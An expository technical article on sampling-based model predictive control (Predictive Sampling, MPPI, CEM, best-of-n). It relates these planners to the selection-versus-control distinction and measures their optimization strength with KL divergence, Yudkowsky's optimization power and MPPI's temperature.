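# Sampling-Based Planners as Search Inside a Control Loop: MPPI, the Cross-Entropy Method and Best-of-n Planning

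## How a controller plans by sampling

A sampling-based planner is a program that controls a machine by trying out actions in simulation before taking any of them. Many times a second, it draws a batch of random action sequences, simulates where each would lead, scores the results, and sends the machine the first action of the best sequence or of a weighted average of the good ones. Then it measures where the machine is and starts again. Roboticists use such planners for walking robots, for arms and hands that push or turn objects, for drones and for self-driving vehicles. Random search is decades old, but only recent hardware runs it fast enough for this job. In *Do My Samples Help?*, Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) ran about 14,000 simulations in parallel, ten times a second, on a single graphics processor.

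The best-known planners of this kind are model predictive path integral control (MPPI), the cross-entropy method (CEM) and best-of-$n$ planning, which keeps only the best of $n$ candidates. They differ mostly in how strongly they favour high-scoring candidates. Favouring them more strongly should give better plans as long as the score is right. But the score comes from a model of the machine and a hand-written objective, and if either is wrong, the planner selects just as strongly for unwanted behaviour.

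### One planning cycle

The *state* $x$ is a list of numbers describing the machine and its surroundings at one instant, such as joint angles, speeds and the position of an object on a table. The *action* $u$ is whatever the controller can set, such as a motor speed or a steering angle. A *dynamics model* $f$ predicts the next state from the current state and action, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. It may be a physics simulator, a few equations or a neural network.

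The planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, the *horizon* $H$, and gives every action sequence $U = (u_0, \ldots, u_{H-1})$ a total *cost*:

$$J(U) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(x_t, u_t) + c_T(x_H)$$

Here $c$ is the penalty for each step, $c_T$ is the penalty for the final state, and lower is better. With a deterministic model, the starting state and the action sequence determine every later state, so the planner only has to search over actions. A *rollout* is one simulated run of a candidate sequence through the model, and $J$ is its total penalty.

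*Model predictive control* (MPC) repeats this calculation in a loop. In each cycle, as Honda (2025) describes in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, the controller observes the current state, computes a good action sequence over the horizon, applies only the first action and shifts the horizon forward by one step. The remaining $H-1$ actions forecast what the machine will do next, and the controller can revise them in the following cycle. Even with a fifty-step plan, it takes only one step before replanning, because the model's predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go, and a new measurement lets the next plan start from the real state.

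On a real machine, the world keeps moving while the planner computes. Dierking and colleagues handle this by having a fast controller follow the most recent plan while the slower planner works on the next one. They also simulate forward from the latest state estimate over the measured delay, so the new plan starts from where the robot should be when the plan takes effect.

The remaining step, in the middle of the cycle, is to find a sequence with a low cost. The crudest method is random shooting, which draws many sequences from a fixed distribution, rolls each one out and picks the one with the lowest cost. Honda notes that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If a good plan requires ten separate numbers to all fall in the best third of their ranges, only about one draw in 59,000 will qualify. Planning fifty steps for a robot arm with seven joints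 means choosing 350 numbers.

### Predictive Sampling

The search becomes more practical when the controller samples near the plan it already has. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (Jordana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two textbook procedures. Pure random search draws each new point without using earlier results. Greedy local search adds Gaussian noise to its current best point and moves only if the new point is better. Both can reach the global optimum under suitable conditions, and both perform worse in high dimensions, but local search tends to do better in practice.

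Predictive Sampling is greedy local search inside an MPC loop. Howell, Gileadi and colleagues introduced it in *Predictive Sampling* (2022), together with MuJoCo MPC, an open-source tool for real-time control built on the MuJoCo physics simulator. They meant the planner as a simple baseline, mostly for teaching, and found it surprisingly competitive with more established methods. Each cycle runs as follows.

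1. Measure the current state.
2. Take the current plan as one candidate and make $n-1$ others by adding Gaussian noise to it.
3. Roll out all $n$ candidates from the measured state and compute $J$ for each.
4. Make the cheapest candidate the new current plan and execute its first action.
5. Go back to the first step, starting from what is left of that plan.

Suppose a trolley on a rail must reach a mark 4 metres away, and each action moves it by $u$ metres. The cost is the sum of the squared distances to the mark after each of three moves. The current plan, (1, 1, 1), takes the trolley to 1, 2 and 3 metres, for a cost of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Adding noise produces two more candidates: (1.5, 0.8, 1.2), which reaches 1.5, 2.3 and 3.5 metres and has a cost of 9.39, and (0.6, 1.3, 0.9), which has a cost of 17.41. The planner keeps the plan with the lowest cost and orders its first move, 1.5 metres.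 If the wheels slip and the sensor reads 1.3 metres, the next batch of rollouts starts from 1.3, so the error does not build up unnoticed even though the model does not include slipping.

Because the unaltered plan is always among the candidates, the chosen plan can never score worse than the old one, at least in the model and from the state just measured. The search in each cycle can therefore use very little computation, and one small improvement can be enough because the next cycle starts from the improved plan.

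Within a single cycle this is best-of-$n$ selection. The candidates are drawn from the *proposal distribution*, here a Gaussian centred on the current plan. Dierking and colleagues run all three planners through a common loop of sampling, rolling out, scoring, updating and selecting, and the planners differ in what they do after scoring. MPPI takes a weighted average of all the candidates instead of keeping the one with the lowest cost. A candidate's weight falls exponentially as its cost rises, at a rate set by a temperature $\lambda$. CEM keeps the lowest-cost fraction $\rho$ of the candidates, called the *elites*, refits the proposal distribution to them, and may draw and refit several times before the machine moves.

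### Selection and control

A planner of this sort optimizes in two places, which are easy to confuse. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) provides a useful pair of terms for distinguishing them. The essay responded to work on whether machine-learning systems might contain optimizers of their own. That work had reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally through a space of options. Demski thought the word covered two quite different things.

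*Selection* is optimization that tries explicit options, evaluates each and outputs one. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm that constructs a possible solution, gets a score for it and then tries another, with only the final output mattering. *Control* is optimization that acts along one real path, where every action matters and none can be undone. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has sensors and fins but flies only one trajectory. It cannot compare that trajectory with others it might have flown, and each correction changes which corrections remain possible.

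A chess program does both selection and control. It is a controller because it plays a real game in which every move matters, but it picks each move by selection, examining a great many moves and evaluating them separately. Demski calls this a common pattern and says that search inside a controller is the best known way to build very powerful controllers. A sampling-based planner works the same way. It does control when it executes actions and selection when it runs rollouts, in which it can simulate a crash, score it and discard it, using only some computing time.

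John Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, prefers to distinguish the two kinds of search by where the options exist, because alternatives that never happened exist only in a model. A route planner searches over things in a model, whereas a thermostat works directly on the room. On this account, the advantage of a model is that it can be reused for many tasks. This fits MPC well, since an engineer can keep the simulator and swap the cost function to get a new behaviour. Working directly on the world has the advantage of avoiding model errors, since it needs no model.

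Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) considers whether selection contains control in people or the reverse. A student who wants to run a large company first selects a career plan and then steers along it, which makes selection look like the outer loop, though Ngo suspects that a further control process, keeping one's identity intact, sits outside both. In MPC, control is the outer loop, and each cycle runs a new selection inside it. One reader objected that the student's choice is itself control, because the student gets only one career. The reader suggested a dancer as a closer example of selection. The dancer learns half a dozen dances, performs them all for a coach and enters the one the coach likes best. The only remaining gap is between the coach's taste and the judge's. Rollouts are rehearsals in this sense, and they can be trusted to the extent that the simulator's scores match those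 the same actions would earn in the real world.

By the end of the essay, Demski is inclined to treat selection and control as two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object, with game-playing programs best viewed both ways. Someone who co-wrote the work Demski criticizes agreed in the comments, and tentatively suggested a reason to care about selectors in particular: given a very different input, a selector will still output something that scores well on its objective, whereas a plain controller may stop working. Likewise, if a robot is in a strange position, its planner will still find a plan that scores well according to its model.

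### Success in the model and success in the world

Such a system can therefore be judged as a selector, by whether it finds high-value options within its model, or as a controller, by whether it reaches its goals in the real environment. Demski compares this difference to the one between map and territory. Drawing more samples improves the planner's success in the model almost by definition, since the best of a thousand draws is on average better than the best of ten. Experiments are needed to find out whether the robot also does better.

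Dierking and colleagues ran that experiment on a real robot arm. In one task the arm pushed a T-shaped block after a moving target while repeatedly hiding the block from its own camera, so the estimate of the block's position drifted. The team compared two planners, each using 9,600 simulated worlds. One tried 9,600 candidates from the single best estimate of the block's position. The other tried 600 candidates, but rolled each out from 16 plausible positions and averaged the costs. Over 20 trials the planner with 600 candidates tracked the target more closely, both with Predictive Sampling and with CEM. Sixteen times as many candidates failed to make up for starting the rollouts in the wrong place. The result does not show that extra candidates do harm, because the two planners also scored their candidates differently.

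Feedback corrected some errors but not others. In simulated versions of the pushing task, a wide range of errors in mass or friction made little difference as long as the planner ran ten times a second. Dierking and colleagues attribute this to the short time between plans, which lets each measurement correct the prediction before the error builds up. In a second task, the arm had to balance a rolling ball on a rimless plate, but each simulation started with the ball rolling too slowly. Running a dozen simulated steps before scoring began let the ball's motion settle, and the arm then reliably kept the ball on the plate for two minutes. When the team dropped those steps and used the saved computation to sample more candidates and replan about twice as often, the tracking was unstable. Replanning could not help much because every new plan started with the same error.

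In the third task the arm struck a puck towards a target and could not influence it after the strike. A wrong friction value now produced large misses. Spreading the simulations over a wide range of friction values helped only a little, but narrowing the range after each observed shot helped considerably more. The task consists almost entirely of selecting one action that cannot be corrected later, so the model's error directly affects the result.

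### When a formula would do

One reader of Demski's essay objected that search is the fallback for cases where control theory cannot supply the answer, whereas Demski had described control as what remains when evaluating options takes too much computation. Search is unnecessary when the mathematics gives the best action directly. For example, nobody needs to simulate patterns of switching a heater on and off to warm a jacuzzi from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit, because no pattern will beat leaving the heater on while the water is too cold and off once it is too hot.

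Demski agreed with most of this but thought it tied search too closely to ignorance. Search works best when the model is good, as in the extreme case of chess, where the rules are known perfectly and no information is hidden. Someone who knows little about a situation can set up neither an optimal controller nor a good search problem. Demski added that each method can use the other. A controller with no direct rule can run a search, and a search with too many options to try can use controller-like cleverness to choose what to try next. The reader answered with an analogy to integration, where adding up small trapezoids gives a decent approximation with little thought, while solving the integral symbolically is harder but often exact.

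Honda notes that standard solvers often handle the problem efficiently when costs are quadratic and the dynamics smooth, and that linear systems with Gaussian noise allow methods with no sampling. Sampling is useful when costs or dynamics are strongly nonlinear or have no usable derivative. The standard example is a hand touching an object, because the forces jump at the moment of contact. Demski's point about dependence on the model still applies without search, since a formula derived from the wrong friction value is also wrong. Predicting less reduces this dependence. A thermostat compares the water temperature with the setting and forecasts nothing, and Wentworth observes that many feedback controllers work well even when their model of the dynamics is not quite correct.

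### KL divergence

Measuring how strongly a planner selects requires a baseline to compare its output with. This baseline is hard to define for a pure controller. Demski gives the example of a missile, which flies only one path, so it is unclear what an unoptimized flight would have been. A sampling-based planner has a natural baseline in its proposal distribution, which describes what the planner would do if it drew one candidate and executed it without looking at the score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection has moved the output from the proposal distribution.

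For a selected distribution $P$ and a proposal distribution $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability after selection to its probability before, with each output weighted by how often it occurs after selection. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

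Suppose a proposal distribution sends a vehicle to the left of an obstacle half the time and to the right half the time. After scoring and selection, the vehicle goes left 90% of the time. The left side contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.763 bits, and the right side contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or −0.232 bits. The divergence is their sum, 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats. It would be zero if selection changed nothing, and one bit if the vehicle always went left after selection. The convention here puts the selected distribution first, and swapping the two distributions would give 0.737 bits.

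The formula includes neither the cost nor the obstacle's actual position. If the planner's map puts the obstacle on the wrong side, the selection that steers the vehicle into it still amounts to the same 0.531 bits.

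## How many bits of optimization n samples provide

The strength of selection in best-of-$n$ planning depends only on $n$ if the candidates are independent draws from the proposal distribution and no two have the same cost. A thousand candidates provide roughly ten bits of optimization, because $\log_2 1000$ is about 10. KL divergence and an older measure that needs only a ranking of the options each give an exact figure, but the two figures differ by a couple of bits.

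### Yudkowsky's measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed the older measure in two 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes gives a share of 2/8, or 2 bits. An optimizer with 20 bits can hit a target that random choice would hit about once in a million tries.

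If the outcomes are not equally likely, the share has to come from a probability distribution that describes what would happen without optimization. Yudkowsky also applies the idea to plans, asking how improbably good a plan is among all the plans available. For a planner, that distribution is the proposal. Let $s$ be the probability that a fresh draw from the proposal costs no more than the chosen plan. The plan's optimization power is then

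$$\text{OP} = -\log_2 s$$

The average for best-of-$n$ can be derived from the distribution for a single draw. A draw lands in the best 10% of the proposal 10% of the time, and the same holds for any other percentage, so its $s$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The probability that $-\ln s$ exceeds $t$ is therefore $e^{-t}$ for any $t \ge 0$. This is also the probability that a light bulb still works after $t$ years if it lasts one year on average and is no more likely to fail as it gets older.

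The best of $n$ candidates has the largest $-\ln s$, which corresponds to the time when the last of $n$ bulbs fails. On average, the first failure takes $1/n$ of a year, the next takes another $1/(n-1)$, and so on until the last bulb, which takes another full year. These times add up to the $n$th harmonic number, $H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{n}$, so best-of-$n$ averages $H_n$ nats, or $H_n/\ln 2$ bits. Ten candidates average 4.23 bits.

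One reader of *Optimization* objected that by this standard the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, since the measure ignores how many options the search evaluates. To judge intelligence, Yudkowsky himself suggested dividing the optimization achieved by the resources used. By that measure, best-of-$n$ becomes less efficient as $n$ grows, falling from 0.42 bits per rollout with ten candidates to 0.011 with a thousand.

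The measure also ignores how much better one option is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) argues that reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. The essay tries weighting outcomes by their value above the worst possible one, but then adding a hypothetical, much worse outcome changes every result. Best-of-$n$ itself depends only on the order of the costs, so it picks the same plan if every cost is cubed.

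### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The KL divergence follows from the same quantity $s$. The chosen plan has a share above $s$ only if all $n$ candidates do, which happens with probability $(1-s)^n$. Its share therefore has probability density $n(1-s)^{n-1}$, compared with a density of 1 for an unselected draw. Because the choice depends only on cost, this is also the ratio of a plan's probability after selection to its probability before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

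$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln(1-s)] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For a single draw, $1-s$ is also equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so $-\ln(1-s)$ has the same distribution as a bulb's lifetime. The best candidate has the largest $1-s$, so its $-\ln(1-s)$ is the shortest of the $n$ lifetimes, which averages $1/n$.

A single candidate has a KL divergence of zero because nothing has been selected. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same candidate 1.44 bits on average, because it measures how good the result was, and some random draws are good. As $n$ grows, the gap between the two measures widens from 1.44 bits (1 nat) to about 2.3 bits (1.6 nats).

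The two measures differ because they depend differently on $ns$, the ratio of the chosen plan's share $s$ to $1/n$, which averages close to 1 when $n$ is large. The log ratio in the KL divergence is approximately $\ln n - ns$, so its average is about 1 nat below $\ln n$. Yudkowsky's measure in nats is $\ln n - \ln(ns)$. Since $-\ln(ns)$ averages about 0.58, this measure averages about 0.58 nats above $\ln n$. If a batch happens to contain a plan ten times rarer than expected, Yudkowsky's measure rises by 2.3 nats, but the log ratio cannot exceed $\ln n$.

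Much of the mathematics of best-of-$n$ comes from work on language models, where one draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one a learned scoring function rates highest. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) notes that $\ln n$ is the natural first guess for the KL divergence, since taking the best of $n$ is something like taking the top $1/n$ of the distribution.

A planner could instead get the full $\ln n$ by drawing candidates until one falls in the top share $w$ of the proposal. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule has a KL divergence of exactly $\ln(1/w)$ and needs $1/w$ draws on average. With $w$ at 1%, it takes an average of 100 draws and reaches 4.61 nats, compared with 3.62 for best-of-100. But the number of draws varies, and about one search in twenty would need more than 300, so a fixed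 $n$ is better for a controller that has to send a command every tenth of a second.

### Ties and repeated outcomes

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL divergence of its best-of-$n$ summaries, and many later papers did the same. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound when there are finitely many possible outcomes. Their simplest example has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. As $n$ grows, the probability of selecting the better one rises from one half towards one, so the KL divergence approaches but never exceeds one bit, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.62 nats for $n = 100$ and keeps growing with $n$.

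We can lay the outcomes along a line from worst to best, giving each a segment whose length equals its probability. Drawing an outcome is then the same as picking a random point on the line, and best-of-$n$ keeps the rightmost of $n$ points. The formula measures how strongly this favours points further to the right. It overstates the divergence because it also counts preferences between points in the same segment, which have no effect on the outcome. The proof adds up the excess from every outcome.

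The excess is small when the same outcome rarely turns up twice in a batch. If no outcome has a probability above $\delta$, the excess is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. It becomes large when $n$ is much greater than one over the probability of the best outcome. Beirami and colleagues also give an example with five outcomes, where the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The KL divergence levels off near 1.39 nats once the search reliably finds the best of the four common outcomes. It rises again only when $n$ approaches 10,000 and the best outcome starts to appear, and it eventually reaches 9.21 nats.

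That proof assumes that no two outcomes have the same score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extends the bound to tied scores and to infinitely many outcomes. The argument starts with the exponential lifetimes used above, for which the formula is exact, and turns them into scores and then into outputs. By the *data-processing inequality*, putting two distributions through the same process can never increase the KL divergence between them, so merging different values, as ties do, can only reduce it. Some recent work treats the formula as a bound, including *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026).

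A planner that adds Gaussian noise to hundreds of numbers will almost never draw the same plan twice, so the main concern is different plans with the same cost. Suppose a robot strikes a puck, and the cost is 0 if the puck lands on the target and 1 if it misses. If half of all candidate strikes land on the target in the simulator, selection can provide at most one bit, no matter how many strikes the planner tries. A cost based on distance from the target's center would let the planner rank the successful strikes as well.

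### What more samples buy

The table gives both measures for three batch sizes, assuming no ties. The score column shows how many standard deviations above the distribution's mean the best candidate scores on average, assuming candidates' scores are normally distributed.

| Samples $n$ | Yudkowsky's measure, average (bits) | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) | Expected best score | Upper limit on score, $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ |
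|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.23 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 7.48 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds a little over three bits of KL divergence, approaching 3.32 as n grows, but the gain in score shrinks. Going from 10 to 100 samples raises the expected best score by 0.97 standard deviations, from 100 to 1,000 by 0.73, and from 1,000 to 10,000 by 0.61.

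The last column comes from a result in Mroueh. If the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no selection method with KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ can raise the average score by more than $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ standard deviations. Best-of-$n$ comes within about 10% of this limit at all three sizes, so another method could raise the score only slightly more at the same divergence. A better method could still reach that divergence with fewer rollouts.

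How quickly the gain from extra samples shrinks depends on the distribution of scores. If good scores have an exponential tail, which falls off more slowly than a normal one, the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 samples average 1.93, 4.19 and 6.49 standard deviations above the mean, so each tenfold increase adds nearly the same improvement. If scores are spread evenly over a fixed range, the gain is 1.70 standard deviations at 100 samples and cannot exceed 1.73. Costs made of squared distances cannot fall below zero, so the improvement available to a planner that uses them is also limited.

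The number of samples needed rises quickly with the amount of selection. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. If the candidates in Dierking and colleagues' block-pushing experiment were independent and never tied, keeping the best would provide 7.8 bits in the batch of 600 and 11.8 in the batch of 9,600. Sixteen times as many candidates would therefore add only four bits.

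KL divergence is a less reliable guide to the amount of optimization when the methods differ. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-$n$ on a language model with reinforcement learning, which retrains the model. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to get similar effects, and they concluded that KL divergence should not be used for such comparisons. Some changes increase the divergence without affecting the score. For example, shifting one normally distributed number by one standard deviation adds half a nat of divergence. If a plan contained twelve numbers that had no effect on the score, shifting each by that much would produce slightly more divergence than best-of-1,000 without improving the plan.

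### The choice of proposal

The number of bits also depends on the distribution the candidates are drawn from. Suppose that a harder push is always better and the planner chooses a push of 3 units. If the proposal is a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, only about one draw in 740 is at least that good, and the push counts for 9.5 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. If the proposal is centred on 2 instead, about one draw in six is, and the same push counts for 2.7 bits.

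Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* saw this as a serious problem for measuring optimization in general. One gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The amount of optimization required depends on how likely the taco was by default, and the reader thought that finding the right default was essentially the whole problem. A planner's default is explicit, but two planners with different proposals may still get the same number of bits for plans of very different quality. A plan can also be far from random even if one cycle adds few bits, because a warm start builds the proposal from a plan that earlier cycles selected.

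For Predictive Sampling, a more sensible baseline than the Gaussian is to pick a candidate from the batch at random. The batch always includes the current plan, unaltered, but a Gaussian gives any single plan a probability of zero, so the KL divergence from the Gaussian is infinite if the unaltered plan is sometimes selected. Compared with picking at random, keeping the best candidate makes any plan at most $n$ times as likely, so the divergence is at most $\ln n$.

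### Correlated candidates and many dimensions

The divergence is at most $\ln n$ even when the candidates depend on one another, but dependence can make it smaller or larger than it would be for independent draws. If all the candidates are identical, choosing among them provides no bits. Suppose instead that the cost falls steadily as one number increases, and the planner draws one candidate from each tenth of that number's distribution. One of the ten candidates will then always come from the best tenth, so the divergence reaches the limit of $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, compared with 1.40 for ten independent draws.

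Positive correlation between candidates reduces the improvement in score. If a planner makes every candidate in a batch by adding noise to one randomly chosen starting plan, they all share the effect of that plan, and selection within the batch cannot change it. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of a thousand falls from 3.24 standard deviations to 2.29, less than for a hundred independent draws. Negative correlation can help in small batches. With two candidates whose scores are always opposite, the expected best is 0.80, compared with 0.56 for two independent ones. This advantage fades in large batches. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations on the expected maximum of $n$ normal variables with any correlations, and independent draws approach that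 bound as $n$ grows.

A plan with more dimensions needs more bits to reach the same quality in each one. The earlier example, a plan whose ten numbers must all fall in the best third of their ranges, requires 15.8 bits. A thousand samples have less than a 2% chance of including such a plan. Each additional number adds 1.58 bits and triples the samples needed, so with twenty numbers only one sample in 3.5 billion qualifies.

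Scores that add up gradually show the same effect. If each number in the robot arm's 350-number plan contributes independently and equally to the score, the best of a thousand plans is still 3.24 standard deviations better than average in total. But the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of contributions, so each contribution improves by an average of $3.24/\sqrt{350}$, or 0.17, of its own standard deviation, and the winning plan is still mostly noise.

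### The first action

Because the machine executes only the first action $u_0$ of each plan, it may receive much less selection than the planner carried out. Write $U$ for the whole plan and $R$ for the actions after the first, with $P$ and $Q$ the distributions after and before selection, as before. The KL divergence of the whole plan splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_U \,\|\, Q_U) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{u_0} \,\|\, Q_{u_0}) + \mathbb{E}_{u_0 \sim P}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{R \mid u_0} \,\|\, Q_{R \mid u_0})\right]$$

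The second part measures the selection in the rest of the plan given the first action. A KL divergence is never negative, so the first action's divergence cannot exceed that of the whole plan. This is the data-processing inequality again, where the processing step discards the later actions.

The more the first action affects the cost, the more of the selection acts on it. If the cost depends only on the first action, as it nearly does in the puck task, all the selection acts on that action. If a plan has fifty one-dimensional actions that contribute equally and independently to a normally distributed score, best-of-1,000 shifts the first action by only 0.46 standard deviations. This is a divergence of about 0.15 bits, out of 8.52 bits for the whole plan.

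The inequality also applies to the machine's resulting motion. If the world responds to a given action in the same way whether or not a planner selected it, the KL divergence of the motion cannot exceed that of the action. The inequality limits how far selection changes the probabilities, but a small change can have large consequences.

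## What temperature does in MPPI

In best-of-$n$ planning, the only way to select harder from a given proposal is to draw more candidates. MPPI has a second setting, the temperature $\lambda$, which changes how hard the planner selects among candidates it has already drawn. MPPI makes its $n$ candidates by adding noise to the current plan, as Predictive Sampling does, and gives candidate $U_i$, with cost $J_i$, the weight

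$$w_i = \frac{e^{-J_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-J_j/\lambda}}$$

and makes the weighted average $\sum_i w_i U_i$ the new plan. A candidate that costs $\lambda$ more than another gets 37% of its weight, and one that costs $2\lambda$ more gets 14%.

The exponential comes from research on controlling noisy systems. In quantum mechanics, a path integral adds up contributions from every path a particle could take. According to the history in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), Hilbert Kappen showed in 2005 that the same technique solves a certain class of noisy control problems. His papers from that year include *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* took a related approach and penalized the controller for the KL divergence between the system's controlled and uncontrolled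 behaviour. *From information theoretic dualities to Path Integral and Kullback Leibler control*, by Theodorou, Dvijotham and Todorov, then derived both approaches from a single inequality. The first MPPI paper, *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015), put the method into an MPC loop and ran the rollouts in parallel on a graphics processor.

In this early work, $\lambda$ could not be chosen freely. The theory required the noise variance to equal $\lambda$ divided by the weight on control effort, so the noise and that weight together determined $\lambda$. It also required actions to enter the dynamics linearly, which rules out most neural-network models. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) removed the second restriction with a new derivation in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, and used the resulting method to drive a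 one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track.

### From a bound to a weighted average

Williams and colleagues assume that the machine does not carry out commands exactly. The planner orders a sequence $U$, and the machine executes a sequence $V$ drawn from a Gaussian centred on $U$ with covariance $\Sigma$. Choosing a plan therefore means choosing a distribution over action sequences. Let $Q$ be a base distribution with density $q$, here the Gaussian around the current plan, and let $P$ be any other distribution, with density $p$. In this derivation $J$ counts only the cost of the states the machine passes through. Then

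$$\ln \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{-J/\lambda}\right] = \ln \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{-J/\lambda}\,\frac{q}{p}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[-\frac{J}{\lambda} - \ln\frac{p}{q}\right]$$

The equality averages over $P$ instead of $Q$ and corrects for the switch with the ratio $q/p$. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Since $\ln(p/q)$ averages to the KL divergence under $P$, multiplying through by $-\lambda$ gives

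$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{-J/\lambda}\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[J] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The left side, known as the free energy, does not depend on $P$, so no choice of $P$ can bring the right side below it. The right side is the expected cost plus a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. If $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussians with the same covariance, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations of the noise, so the penalty in effect penalizes control effort.

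The two sides are equal when the quantity inside the logarithm, $e^{-J/\lambda} q/p$, is the same for every sequence. This happens for exactly one distribution:

$$p^*(V) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-J(V)/\lambda}\, q(V), \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{-J/\lambda}\right]$$

Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, also work out how far every other distribution falls short:

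$$\mathbb{E}_P[J] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = -\lambda \ln Z + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^*)$$

The last term is zero only if $P$ is $P^*$, so $P^*$ is the unique minimizer.

A planner usually cannot sample from $P^*$ directly, and it needs a single plan to send to the machine. Williams and colleagues therefore approximate $P^*$ with a Gaussian of covariance $\Sigma$, choosing its centre $U$ to minimize $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^* \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(U, \Sigma))$. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half a squared distance from the centre, so the best centre minimizes the average squared distance to sequences drawn from $P^*$. That point is their mean, $U^* = \mathbb{E}_{P^*}[V]$.

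The planner estimates this mean by importance sampling, which means drawing from one distribution and reweighting the draws to represent another. It draws $n$ sequences from $Q$ and weights each by $p^*/q$, which is $e^{-J/\lambda}/Z$. Dividing by the total weight removes the unknown $Z$ and gives the formula at the start of this section. In code, the planner first subtracts the lowest cost in the batch from every cost, which leaves the normalized weights unchanged but prevents all the exponentials from rounding to zero.

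If the base distribution is the machine's uncontrolled behaviour instead, each weight gains a second factor that pulls the plan back towards applying no control. The strength of that pull depends on $\lambda$, so lowering the temperature also weakens the penalty on control effort. Williams and colleagues separate the two effects by centring the base distribution on a fraction $\alpha$ of the current plan. An engineer can then adjust $\alpha$ to keep this penalty constant while changing $\lambda$.

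### Temperature as a price

The same distribution also minimizes expected cost when the KL divergence from the base can be at most $K$ nats. The standard method adds this constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$, which gives $\mathbb{E}_P[J] + \lambda\,(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) - K)$. Because $K$ is constant, the minimizer is again $P^*$, with $\lambda$ set so that the divergence equals $K$. The temperature $\lambda$ is therefore the amount, per nat, by which a small increase in $K$ lowers the expected cost.

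Most planners fix $\lambda$ rather than a limit on the KL divergence from the sampling distribution, so the amount of selection varies with the costs in each batch. Doubling every cost has the same effect on the weights as halving $\lambda$. Adding the same amount to every candidate's cost leaves the weights unchanged. Neither change affects which candidate best-of-$n$ picks.

Suppose a batch contains four plans with costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table gives their weights at three temperatures, the KL divergence between those weights and equal weights of 0.25 each, and the effective sample size, which the next part defines.

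| $\lambda$ | Weights | Weighted average of the costs | KL divergence (nats) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.21, 0.17 | 1.19 | 0.04 | 3.72 |
| 1 | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 2.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.29 | 1.04 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the cost and the penalty add up to 0.95. Equal weights would give a cost of 1.50 and no penalty, while putting all the weight on the lowest-cost plan would give a cost of 0 and a penalty of 1.39. Cubing the costs, to 0, 1, 8 and 27, would raise the divergence at $\lambda = 1$ from 0.44 to 0.80 nats without changing the ranking.

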